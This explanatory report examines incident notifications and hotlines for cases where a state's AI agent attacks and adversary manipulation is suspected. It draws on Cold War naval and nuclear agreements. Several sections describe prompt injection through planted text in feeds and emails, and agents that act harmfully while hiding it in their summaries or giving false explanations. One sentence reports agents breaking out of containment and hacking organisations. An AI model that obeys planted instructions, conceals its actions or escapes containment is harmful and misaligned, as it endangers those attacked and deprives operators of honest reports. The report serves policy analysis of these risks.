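# Incident notification channels and hotlines for suspected adversary-induced AI actions

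## When a state's AI agent attacks and manipulation is suspected

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, networks or weapons with little human input at each step. Because it acts on what it reads, anyone who can change what it reads has some chance of changing what it does. Suppose a state's agent attacks another country, and the state suspects that an adversary manipulated the agent in this way. The state then has to tell the attacked country that its own agent carried out the attack, that the attack was unintended, and that it suspects manipulation. The attacked country has to decide, perhaps within minutes, how much of that to believe.

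A hotline is a standing communications link between governments or militaries for urgent use. A notification is a message in an agreed form that reports an incident. The notifying state, which owns the agent, warns the receiving state, which was hit by the agent's action or could misread it. Such arrangements are very new for AI. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying Reuters, describes a September 2026 proposal that each country tell the other when an autonomous system does something that could be mistaken for an attack.

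### Agents and planted input

An AI agent works through a task in steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The agent chooses a step, carries it out with a tool (such as a browser, an email account or a boat's throttle), and reads the result before choosing the next. Much of what it reads comes from people its owner has never met.

Planted input is text, data or a signal that an adversary places where an AI agent will read it, to change what the agent does. The main form is prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes it as someone hiding instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's output, which the agent reads and obeys. An adversary-induced action is one that an agent took because of planted input and that its owner did not intend.

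How often manipulation works depends on the model and on how many tries the attacker gets. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published test results for its new model Claude Opus 5. Anthropic built the test with the security firm Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and other developers. The attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as destroying data or moving money. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. With a single try, the rates were 0.2% and 3.1%. These are a developer's figures about its own product, but Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through public services that may have had some. Any bias from this difference would favor the competitors.

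A low success rate per try can be misleading. In a separate set of coding tests, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the tries worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Filters that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it reduced that to 4. Anthropic points out that few real attackers could make 200 tries unnoticed, since each one raises the chance of detection. But an agent that continuously reads the same public feed gives a patient adversary many chances to try unnoticed.

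Defences are improving quickly. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder covered this result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly says that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

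All of these tests concern office work and programming, so an agent that commands boats might do better or worse. The results do show that planted input can cause an agent to misbehave, so a state that gives this explanation could be telling the truth. But such attacks succeed rarely enough against a well-defended model that a receiving state has no reason to assume one occurred. The more robust a state claims its agents are, the less believable it is when it says that someone hijacked one.

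A state also cannot rule out planted input by pointing to its own testing. Help Net Security reports on researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH who retrained small models on collections of successful attacks. In three of four set-ups, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the attack tools rewording the same few tricks, so that thousands of attacks used few distinct methods. The models and the test were small, but a state's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of attacks is weaker assurance than it sounds.

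### An invented scenario

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, in November 2026 that concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or widening a war are still lacking. The invented scenario below is the running example from here on.

- **02:10.** An AI agent that directs State A's uncrewed patrol boats has one of them fire on a State B survey ship.
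- **02:16.** State A's operators stop the agent.
- **03:00.** The operators find suspicious text in a maritime-notice feed, a stream of warnings to shipping that the agent reads.

No one knows who planted the text. State B itself is a suspect.

The setting is plausible. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

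State B is a possible suspect even though its own ship was shot at. It might have wanted a pretext, or a public demonstration that State A's boats are unsafe. It might have meant only to steer the boats away from its survey and provoked the attack by accident. A third state could have hoped to set the two against each other. It's also possible that whoever wrote the instruction never had State A in mind, since, as Anthropic observes, one malicious instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a particular victim.

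### Why a malfunction is the simpler case

When an autonomous system malfunctions without outside interference, only two parties are involved, the owner and the victim. Even then, CNAS notes, a country whose forces come under fire from such a system has to judge whether the shot was a signal from the other side's leaders or an accident. CNAS adds that this problem is not new, because governments have never been sure that an adversary's human crews were following orders either.

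An attack by a state's AI agent may also have been intended by a third party who manipulated the agent with planted input. If the attacked state then retaliated against the agent's owner, it would punish the wrong party and might do exactly what the third party wanted.

To the survey ship's crew, though, all the possible causes look alike, because each leaves the same hole in the hull. A commander may have given the order. The gun or the software may have failed. The agent may have followed its rules in a situation nobody foresaw and done what no commander would have wanted, which CNAS distinguishes from malfunction because the system worked as designed. The agent may have gone beyond its task with no outside prompting, as Tom's Hardware reports that several advanced agents did in 2026 when they apparently broke out of containment and hacked organisations. Or an adversary may have planted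 something to manipulate the agent.

State A can't easily find out whether its agent was manipulated, either. Unlike an ordinary fault, planted input has an author, who may have worked hard to hide it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message gets it to mark a critical deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary.

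Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on real-world rates, because the contestants could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger. Criminals rarely know that much, but an intelligence service that has studied a rival's patrol boats for a year might come closer.

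The finding about concealment matters more to State A's operators than the rates do. An agent influenced by planted input may give a plausible but false explanation of what it did, so asking it why it fired tells the operators very little. A record of its steps usually exists, but Dziemian and colleagues found such records too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. In the scenario, the operators take 44 minutes after stopping the agent to find a piece of text that is only suspicious. Showing that the text caused the shot, and then who wrote it, could easily take days, and State B will not wait that long to decide what to do about the other boats.

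A state that ordered the attack, whether to test State B's nerve or to drive off the survey, would also claim that somebody had tampered with its agent. It could even plant incriminating text in the feed before or after the shot. Outsiders can't check the claim by looking at the boat because, as CNAS notes, nobody can observe or inspect an autonomous system's programming from the outside.

### Four claims inside one explanation

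"Somebody tricked our agent" sounds like a single statement. It contains four, and they differ a good deal in when State A can know them and in what it gives away by making them:

1. The agent was ours.
2. No one ordered this.
3. It has been stopped.
4. Someone else caused it.

State A can make the first claim almost at once. In the scenario, State B probably knows this already because it saw the boat. If the agent had attacked a computer network instead, State B might not have known whose it was. The admission would then be far more useful to State B and do far more harm to State A.

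The second claim, that no one ordered the shot, is hard to establish because it covers everyone with authority over the boats. A foreign ministry can't know it is true until the navy has asked down the chain of command, and the navy may have reasons to answer slowly. If the state has accepted a rule that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, the claim also comes close to admitting that it broke that rule. VOA reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to such a rule in November 2026, though no written statement from the talks includes it.

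State B needs the third claim most urgently, since it bears on the next ten minutes. State B can hold its fire if the danger is over, but may have to sink the remaining boats if it isn't. State A must word this claim carefully. CNAS points out that operators who lose their communications link to an autonomous system can't recall it, so the agent at headquarters may have stopped while a boat is still carrying out its last instruction. Other agents may also read the same feed. At 02:16 State A can honestly say that it has stopped this agent. Until its operators find the text at 03:00, they don't know to ask whether anything else in the fleet might fire.

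The fourth claim comes last and has the least evidence behind it. It is true only if the text made the agent fire and an outsider put the text there, and State A has established neither by 03:00. It is also the only accusation among the four claims, and in the scenario the accused may be the government that receives the message.

One of the four claims can turn out to be false while the others remain true. Suppose investigators find out a week later that the suspicious text was a genuine but clumsily written notice, which the agent misread. The fourth claim is then false, but the first three are unaffected. If State A presented all four as one story on the first night, though, State B will reasonably wonder what else in the story was wrong. This is a strong reason to keep the claims separate from the beginning. Another is that each needs its own kind of evidence.

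### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that a sender can send without losing anything or committing to anything. A guilty state can send it as easily as an innocent one, so by itself it gives the receiving state little reason to change its mind.

A costly signal is a statement or act that a dishonest sender would find too expensive or too risky to copy. It is informative because the innocent are more willing to send it than the guilty.

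CNAS compares a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath with a navy painting its boats to show how autonomous they are. The pilot's signal is believable because the missiles have to be there, whereas the navy could paint its boats any way it liked. CNAS argues that such markings would help only if states had strong incentives to mark truthfully and few to deceive.

To illustrate the size of the difference with made-up numbers, suppose State B initially sees a 50% chance that the shot was deliberate. An innocent State A would send the message "somebody tricked our agent" 95 times in 100, and a guilty one 90 times in 100. Because the ratio between those figures is close to one, the message should lower State B's estimate only to about 49%. Now suppose State A pulls every patrol boat out of the area within the hour, in view of State B. An innocent state might do this 60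 times in 100, and a guilty one, which wanted the survey ship gone, only 10. The chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 14%.

On the same numbers, silence is worse than either. An innocent state stays silent 5 times in 100 and a guilty one 10 times, so if State B hears nothing, it should raise its estimate that State A is guilty to about 67%. A message that is easy to send earns State A almost no trust, but failing to send it still does harm.

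The four claims differ in how much the sender gives up or risks by making them. By saying "The agent was ours", the sender gives up the chance to deny everything later. Saying "Someone else caused it" risks almost nothing. "It has been stopped" also risks little at the moment of sending, but State B has radar, and if a second boat opens fire at 02:30, the lie will be exposed within a quarter of an hour. A state that plans further attacks has little use for a claim that its next shot will disprove, so State B can give this one some weight immediately, and more with each quiet hour.

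## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and other duties to report

Rival militaries were explaining unintended acts to each other long before they had AI agents. Between 1971 and 1998, the United States signed three agreements on such acts with the Soviet Union and one with China. All four are confidence-building measures, steps short of arms control that lower the risk of states misreading each other. None mentions AI, but they are the closest existing models for a state that has to report an attack by its own AI agent.

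### The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and often dangerously. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, describes aircraft passing near one another, ships bumping, and threatening movements by both sides. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker scraped against Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* describes further incidents involving destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971.

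Naval staffs settled the text quickly, in two nine-day sessions. Smith attributes the speed to their practical approach and to keeping the subject away from political attention. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit there. It was one of nearly a dozen agreements from that week, and as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes, the big arms control treaties overshadowed it.

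The Incidents at Sea Agreement forbids particular acts but does not limit the size or weapons of the two fleets. Ships may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or illuminate their bridges. Surveillance ships must keep a safe distance, and aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships. A 1973 protocol also bans simulated attacks on non-military ships. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to the fleet, gives more specific rules that prohibit pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, shining searchlights into cockpits, using lasers harmfully, and intentionally interfering with communications.

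A witness can see nearly everything the Incidents at Sea Agreement prohibits. Pointing a gun at another ship breaks the rule whatever the captain intended, so the two navies can discuss the violation without first agreeing on the motive. That would be valuable when an adversary is suspected of manipulating an AI system.

The agreement also created three duties to pass on information. The first requires each side to give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, using the ordinary radio warnings to mariners. The suspicious text in the scenario appeared in a feed of this kind, which is an attractive target because every ship reads it.

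After an incident, the two sides exchange information through their naval attachés, the naval officers posted to each other's capitals. Under the 2008 instruction, a US ship promptly sends a message with the vessels' positions, courses and speeds and the signals they exchanged. The head of the US Navy may use that message to raise the incident with the Russian attaché shortly afterwards. Officers must not delay the message while they gather documentation, for which they have another 15 working days.

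Under the instruction, these exchanges are not diplomatic protests, and officers should not describe them as such. The US government makes any protest through diplomats. An admiral can therefore ask what happened in an incident without his government having to take a position on who was to blame.

The U.S. Navy asks ships for a written chronology, which includes whether each side acknowledged the other's signals, and a chart of everyone's movements. Clear video is "by far the most convincing evidence", preferably with part of the filming ship in the foreground to give perspective. Ships must also clear up any discrepancies with their earlier reports, so the navy evidently expects some first reports to be wrong. They must also report Russian accusations against them. The details of an incident stay unclassified unless operations require secrecy.

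The two navies meet each year to review the past year's incidents. Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when some form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had complained about how American aircraft joined up on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Other countries copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow.

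### Did the agreement or détente reduce the incidents?

Lehman said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. This was an official's impression, given without figures, and he had already praised the agreement in public. Any count would also need careful handling because it would include only reported incidents. In *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a message to all commands, the U.S. Navy complains that its own ships underreport incidents with Russia. One reason is that an encounter can pass as "safe and professional" under a different reporting rule and still violate the agreement. The number of reported incidents can therefore fall because ships behave better or because captains report less.

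The main rival explanation for there being fewer incidents at sea is détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. Détente surely helped produce the agreement, which needed Soviet consent to talks and came out of a summit. But if it also caused the decline in incidents, they should have increased again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts how the United States sent USS Harlan County to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea in spring 1980 and alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April. Two more incidents followed that month. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the yearly review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets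 might then claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate it. He also argued that the review existed to deal with violations, so a run of them was a reason to hold it.

Cifrino won, and the American delegation went to Moscow. It declined the extravagant social programme outside the capital, which annoyed the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews of 1981 to 1983 were sparse but cordial.

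Lehman's favourable verdicts date from 1983 and 1985, when political relations were far worse than in 1972, so détente can't be the whole explanation. The agreement may not be either, since the two navies might have learned to keep their distance without a treaty after twenty years of operating near each other. Détente probably made the agreement possible, and the yearly reviews probably helped to restrain behaviour after détente ended, though how much they helped is unknown.

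The review has also outlasted later breakdowns in relations. Copp (2016) reported in *Navy chief* that the US Navy stopped communicating regularly with the Russian navy after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the yearly meeting went ahead. The message about underreporting, dated 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, still included instructions for commands to prepare for the next consultations.

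Attendance has not always led to restraint, however. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* lists Russian fighters harassing the destroyer USS Donald Cook in April 2016 and a Russian frigate interfering with an American carrier group that June. The agreement can correct a captain's recklessness when his superiors also want it to stop, but it does much less when a government wants its ships to intimidate.

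### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, or Accidents Measures Agreement, came eight months before the Incidents at Sea Agreement and has a very different subject. In its introduction to the text, the U.S. Department of State traces the agreement to the worry that a malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorized action could set off a nuclear war despite every precaution.

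Each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must immediately try to make it harmless or destroy it without causing damage. Each side must also notify the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could create a risk of war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation, and may offer or request information. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline between the two governments.

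The word "unexplained" means that a state has to send the warning before it knows the cause. Of the four claims in State A's explanation, the 1971 duties require something close to "the agent was ours" and "it has been stopped". The sender doesn't have to show that no one ordered the act or that someone else caused it. Similarly, under the clause on interference, if an adversary planted false data in a missile warning system, the owner would have to report signs of interference but wouldn't have to name a culprit.

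An agent that handled missile warnings could therefore trigger these duties. The 1971 agreement covers only nuclear risks, so it would not apply to State A's patrol boat, and it does not require a state to report an unexplained attack by its own forces involving conventional weapons or computer networks. A 1986 convention that created a similar duty for reactor accidents is also limited to nuclear risks.

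### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The 1972 agreement stops at the edge of territorial waters. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar forum for encounters on land and nearer the coast, and a joint working group drafted one in six meetings. The result was the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*, which the United Nations published in 1990. It covers four activities in peacetime, when the two sides' forces are close to each other:

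- entering the other side's territory unintentionally or through force majeure, meaning circumstances beyond anyone's control
- using a laser in a way that could cause harm
- hampering the other side's forces, in a way that could cause harm, inside a jointly designated "Special Caution Area"
- interfering with command and control networks in a way that could cause harm

The agreement mostly adds procedures to the earlier ones. A crew that realises it may stray across a border must keep trying to contact the other side. If the other side notices first, it must keep trying to reach the crew to warn them and find out what is happening. Anyone who can't make radio contact must try agreed signals and also call their own forces, who raise the matter through other channels. The host country then looks after the crew, protects their equipment and helps them repair it and leave.

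The duty to report, when it falls on the side that notices first, would suit incidents involving AI agents well. In the scenario, State A's operators took six minutes after the shot to stop the agent. The survey ship's crew knew within seconds that something was wrong, and a call from them might have helped the operators stop it sooner.

Article VI comes closest to the case of planted input. Personnel who detect interference with their command and control networks may tell the other side's personnel if they believe those personnel are causing it. If the other side finds that it is the cause, it must stop quickly. The complaint requires no proof or diplomatic accusation. State A might well want to approach State B this way.

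But Article VI as written wouldn't fit the scenario. The agreement defines interference as actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the systems that carry signals and information for controlling forces. Planted input need not do any of these things, and the maritime-notice feed was working properly when it delivered the suspicious text. The article also gives State A no way to raise suspicions about a third country, and it makes the warning optional.

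The rules on straying across a border cover "personnel and equipment" that enter through force majeure or through unintentional actions by those personnel, and "personnel" means individuals. If a manipulated agent steers an uncrewed boat into foreign waters, no individual has made a mistake. A lawyer reading the rules generously might call the planted input force majeure, but a state that had just found an armed boat in its harbour might reject that reading.

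### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an uncrewed US Air Force MQ-9 in international airspace over the Black Sea, and the United States lost the drone. Before the collision, Russian aircraft had dumped fuel on the drone and flown in front of it. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), this conduct would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

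The drone fell outside the agreement because the 1972 text defines aircraft as manned military craft. The text similarly requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. It made no difference that the drone belonged to the air force, because the US Navy's instruction also applies the agreement to air force and army units over international waters.

The 1989 agreement's wider definition covers any military aircraft except spacecraft, including drones such as the MQ-9. But dumping fuel on an aircraft over international waters, or colliding with it, is not among the four activities that the agreement covers. The Incidents at Sea Agreement forbade this behaviour but protected only crewed aircraft, so neither agreement prohibited it against a drone.

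Unlike the drone over the Black Sea, which was the victim, State A's uncrewed boat fired the shot. The 1972 definitions don't cover the boat either. Without an officer or crew, it isn't a warship under that text, so the ban on pointing guns doesn't apply to it, and State A has no duty to report the shot through its attaché. The United Nations text of the 1989 agreement uses the phrase "any warship or auxiliary ship" without mentioning a crew, but a gunshot at sea is not one of the four activities the agreement covers. An agent that broke into a computer network would almost always fall outside both agreements, except if it disrupted the command network of nearby forces.

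A state can still report voluntarily, as State A's navy could by ringing the attaché at 02:20. But because the navy has no obligation to report, it cannot say that it is merely following a routine that applies to every incident.

### Why the US-China agreement is weaker

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed an agreement to set up a consultation mechanism on military maritime safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. The agreement, best known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, provides for regular meetings about safety at sea but contains no rules of conduct, no table of signals and no duty to report individual incidents within a set time.

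When American officers went to Moscow in 1980, they could point to specific rules that both sides had signed. The 1998 agreement gave American and Chinese officers no such list. Shugart notes that Beijing may also believe that an incident in the Taiwan Strait, or inside the line that China draws around most of the South China Sea, happened in its own waters or airspace. A meeting about safe distances can then easily become an argument about whether the American ship should have been there.

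Political disputes have also disrupted the meetings with China more easily than those with the Soviet Union. China cancelled the maritime safety talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, whereas the Americans went to Moscow for talks less than five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Shugart argues that Chinese officials tend to see military communication links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour. They may also want American commanders to feel that operating near China is risky, an aim that a reliable safety channel would undermine.

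The United States and China added rules of conduct in a 2014 memorandum and a 2015 supplement on air encounters. Shugart finds that the 2014 memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships, and he wants the two countries to extend these texts to uncrewed craft. The memorandum includes a warning to commanders against shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but nothing on blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link. Planting false text for the vessel's AI agent to read is even further from what the drafters had in mind.

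### What carries over, and what assumes a captain

The narrow scope of the 1972 agreement is worth copying. The two navies agreed on a short list of visible acts and left out what neither would discuss. Submarines are covered only when they are on the surface. An agreement on AI agents would naturally start with those controlling armed boats and aircraft that other people can see. AI agents hidden in foreign computer networks are more like submerged submarines, and a state is unlikely to promise to report on something whose existence it denies. Excluding them would leave out a large part of the danger, but a broader agreement might never get signed.

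The practice of direct contact between professional counterparts carries over to AI incidents with an adjustment. Naval officers broadly agree on what a dangerous turn looks like, even when their governments are barely speaking, but software engineers in rival militaries have no such shared practice for judging whether an AI agent should have trusted a line of text. An officer who knows that an AI-controlled boat fired may also not know why. Each side would therefore probably need a pair of contacts, an operator and an engineer, and would need to know the other side's pair beforehand.

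Routine review carries over best, because it gives both sides a reason to keep records and a place to raise small problems before they grow. But the meetings are a year apart, and State A may have replaced the agent that fired by the next one. The U.S. Navy tells fleet commanders to keep their documentation until the results of the review arrive. For an AI agent, that documentation would have to include the exact version of the software and everything it had read.

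Other features depend on having a person at the scene. The 1989 agreement defines a commander as "the individual with authority to command or lead" a ship, aircraft or unit, and its lowest level of communication is between two such commanders. An officer ashore might meet the definition. But if he is supervising thirty boats, he may not hear the survey ship calling one of them by radio, and the people hit by the shot may know about it before he does.

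The yearly review also depends on someone being able to explain what happened and why. A captain usually knows why he turned to port, even if he lies about it, but State A's operators can't get a dependable answer by asking the agent. Lehman's success story also relied on crews who changed their habits when told to. The operators can't be sure that an admiral's order will stop the agent's behaviour, because an agent with new instructions may still obey the next planted text if it is worded differently.

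Applied to AI agents, the 1989 agreement's rule for straying across a border would create a new danger. The rule requires an intruding crew to take into consideration any appropriate instructions from the other side. A human crew can judge whether a radio message comes from the coast guard and whether the instruction makes sense. If an AI agent had orders to heed radio messages from a foreign military, anyone with a transmitter could feed it planted input. If its owner programmed it to ignore such messages, it couldn't comply with the agreement.

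## Hotlines and what makes them fail

If State A's navy decides at 02:20 to warn State B, it needs a link that already works and someone at the other end who will act on the message. Governments have set up dozens of such links since 1963. In most of the known failures, the equipment worked, but the people at the other end did not answer or pass the warning on, or their government had stopped communicating with the other side.

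### From teletype to email

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to get through diplomatic channels. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the two governments then moved quickly. The United States proposed a direct link that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the link was running by 30 August.

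According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the hotline between Washington and Moscow used teletype machines, which print out what someone types on a distant machine, rather than telephones. A cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected the machines, as did a separate radio circuit. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) between the two governments, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), required each government to keep the link working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian. Each government gave the other four sets of machines for its own alphabet. Each also prepared the code tapes that the other needed to read its messages, and handed them over through the other's embassy in its own capital. The governments could not have done any of this in time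 if they had waited for a crisis to begin.

Accounts differ on why the link carried text. The usual explanation is that listeners easily misunderstand speech, while a leader can draft a written message with care and leave the translation to the receiving side. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) says instead that the technology for a telephone link was not available. That can't be the whole reason, since the first leg of the cable circuit ran through a transatlantic telephone cable, though a secure voice line all the way to Moscow may not have been possible. When Washington and Moscow agreed on a separate voice line in 1990 (Electrospaces, 2012), they kept the written one.

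State A would also have good reason to write. It is sure the boat was its own but only suspects that someone planted the text, and a tired interpreter could easily turn "we suspect" into "we know".

The written link gained satellite circuits in 1978, under a 1971 agreement, then fax machines in 1986, so that leaders could send maps and charts, and email in 2008. The text on fax machines, Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1984), includes a small provision that an AI link could copy. It gave the operators a separate line for typing to each other before a fax went through, with a printer to keep a copy of everything they exchanged.

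FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* quotes the original American view that the link should be for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 1967 the United States used it partly to prevent misunderstandings about fleet movements. Leaders have also used it to threaten. Miller quotes Henry Kissinger's memoir, in which Kissinger says he sent a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". President Carter said he used it for his toughest message in office, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Arriving on a hotline therefore does not make a message more credible, and a state that wanted to deceive its rival would use the hotline too.

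### Staffed centres and preset formats

A leaders' hotline bypasses most of the government, including anyone who might know how a patrol boat's software works. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, exchange notifications around the clock at working level. John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Navy Secretary, was one of the two senators behind the idea. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) explains that the senators also wanted the centres to host talks on nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents. The Soviet delegation insisted on a narrower role, and the centres ended up mainly passing on the notices that other treaties required, which gave them daily work.

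The American centre, the NRRC, works in three eight-hour shifts and must always have a Russian speaker on duty. Each type of notice has its own fixed layout, which lists what the drafter should include, and agreed wording regular enough for computers to translate some notices. When something urgent arrives, the watch officer phones the military and intelligence agencies before preparing the written version. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that the two sides test the line every two hours with a person at each end. They also note that the notices are in effect authorised in advance, so nobody senior has to approve each one or pick up a phone.

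On 11 September 2001 the centre also carried a message that no treaty provided for. The United States was raising its military alert level, which Moscow could have taken as preparation for war. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a notice through the centre. It gave the new alert level and continued: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

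Gottemoeller and Zhukov treat this as the centres' clearest success. It shows that a link in daily use can carry an unplanned message when another link has failed. But Russia had little reason to doubt the message, because people around the world were watching the attack on the United States. A country receiving a message from State A would have more reason for doubt, because State A's own boat would have just shot at it.

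Washington and Moscow extended the arrangement to cyber incidents in 2013. According to American press reports, the Obama administration used it in the autumn of 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. That was an accusation, which the accused can deny, so it is weak evidence of how the link would handle an admission. Cyber notices are also rare. The American centre's figures, printed by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, show 26 from 2017 to 2022, including those it exchanged with a European security organisation. Over the same years it handled more than 2,000 notices a year under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Watch officers who see a few cyber notices a year can't know that format as well as the ones they handle every day.

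The United Nations also keeps a worldwide directory of cyber contact points. Participating states name diplomatic and technical contacts, and the UN sends test messages to check whether they reply. The directory would help a state that has no hotline to the country its agent hit, but participation is voluntary, and replying to a test does not commit a contact to act in a crisis.

The busiest link may be the one that American and Russian air operations centres used over Syria. Miller cites press reports from 2017 that it was used up to twelve times a day. It connected the people running the flights, and both air forces needed it to avoid collisions.

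### No one answers

Washington and Beijing agreed on a hotline in April 1998. Thirteen months later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline after the bombing went unanswered. Calls went unanswered again in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The two defence ministries have their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, which China did not use in 2023 when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States and the Americans shot it down.

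This account is second-hand and does not explain the silence. China may have refused the calls deliberately, because it did not want to be seen accepting an explanation within hours of the bombing of its embassy and preferred to show its anger first. Or perhaps nobody near the phone had permission to speak. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say the Chinese government is not used to routine communications without constant oversight by senior officials.

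State A's response should depend on why State B is silent. If State B's duty officer lacks authority, the two governments can agree in advance on a preset notice that the officer may accept and pass on without asking anyone. If State B is refusing on purpose, a preset notice will not make it talk, but State A can still send one. A phone call fails when nobody picks up, but a government that does not intend to reply can still read a written notice, as the Russians could have done with the American message of 2001.

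### The call takes two days to arrange

Karson and Koh also report that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If State A's boat fired at 02:10 on a Monday and its defence ministry asked for a call at once, the two sides would not speak until early Wednesday, long after State B had decided what to do about the other boats.

The two-day delay comes from the rule, not the equipment, since a telephone line connects in seconds. Two days may suit ministers who want to prepare for a conversation. The rule might be looser in a real emergency, but nobody should plan on that. The United States has such defence lines with at least 23 countries, according to Electrospaces, but having a line evidently doesn't mean that anyone can use it quickly.

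Speed alone would not be enough. Karson and Koh object that the people on the existing US-Chinese links lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. A duty officer who hears that "the agent read a planted notice" may think "agent" means a spy and record it that way.

### The warning stops at the wrong desk

In January 1995 Russia's early warning system detected a Black Brant XII, a research rocket launched by Norwegian scientists. The scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, as the procedure required. But according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons still unknown, and the early warning crews knew nothing about the launch. President Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes he and his top commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases from which they could order a nuclear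 strike.

Norway had done everything it was asked to do. The sender of a notification usually can't see what happens to it inside the other government, and an acknowledgement from the foreign ministry would have confirmed only that the ministry had received it.

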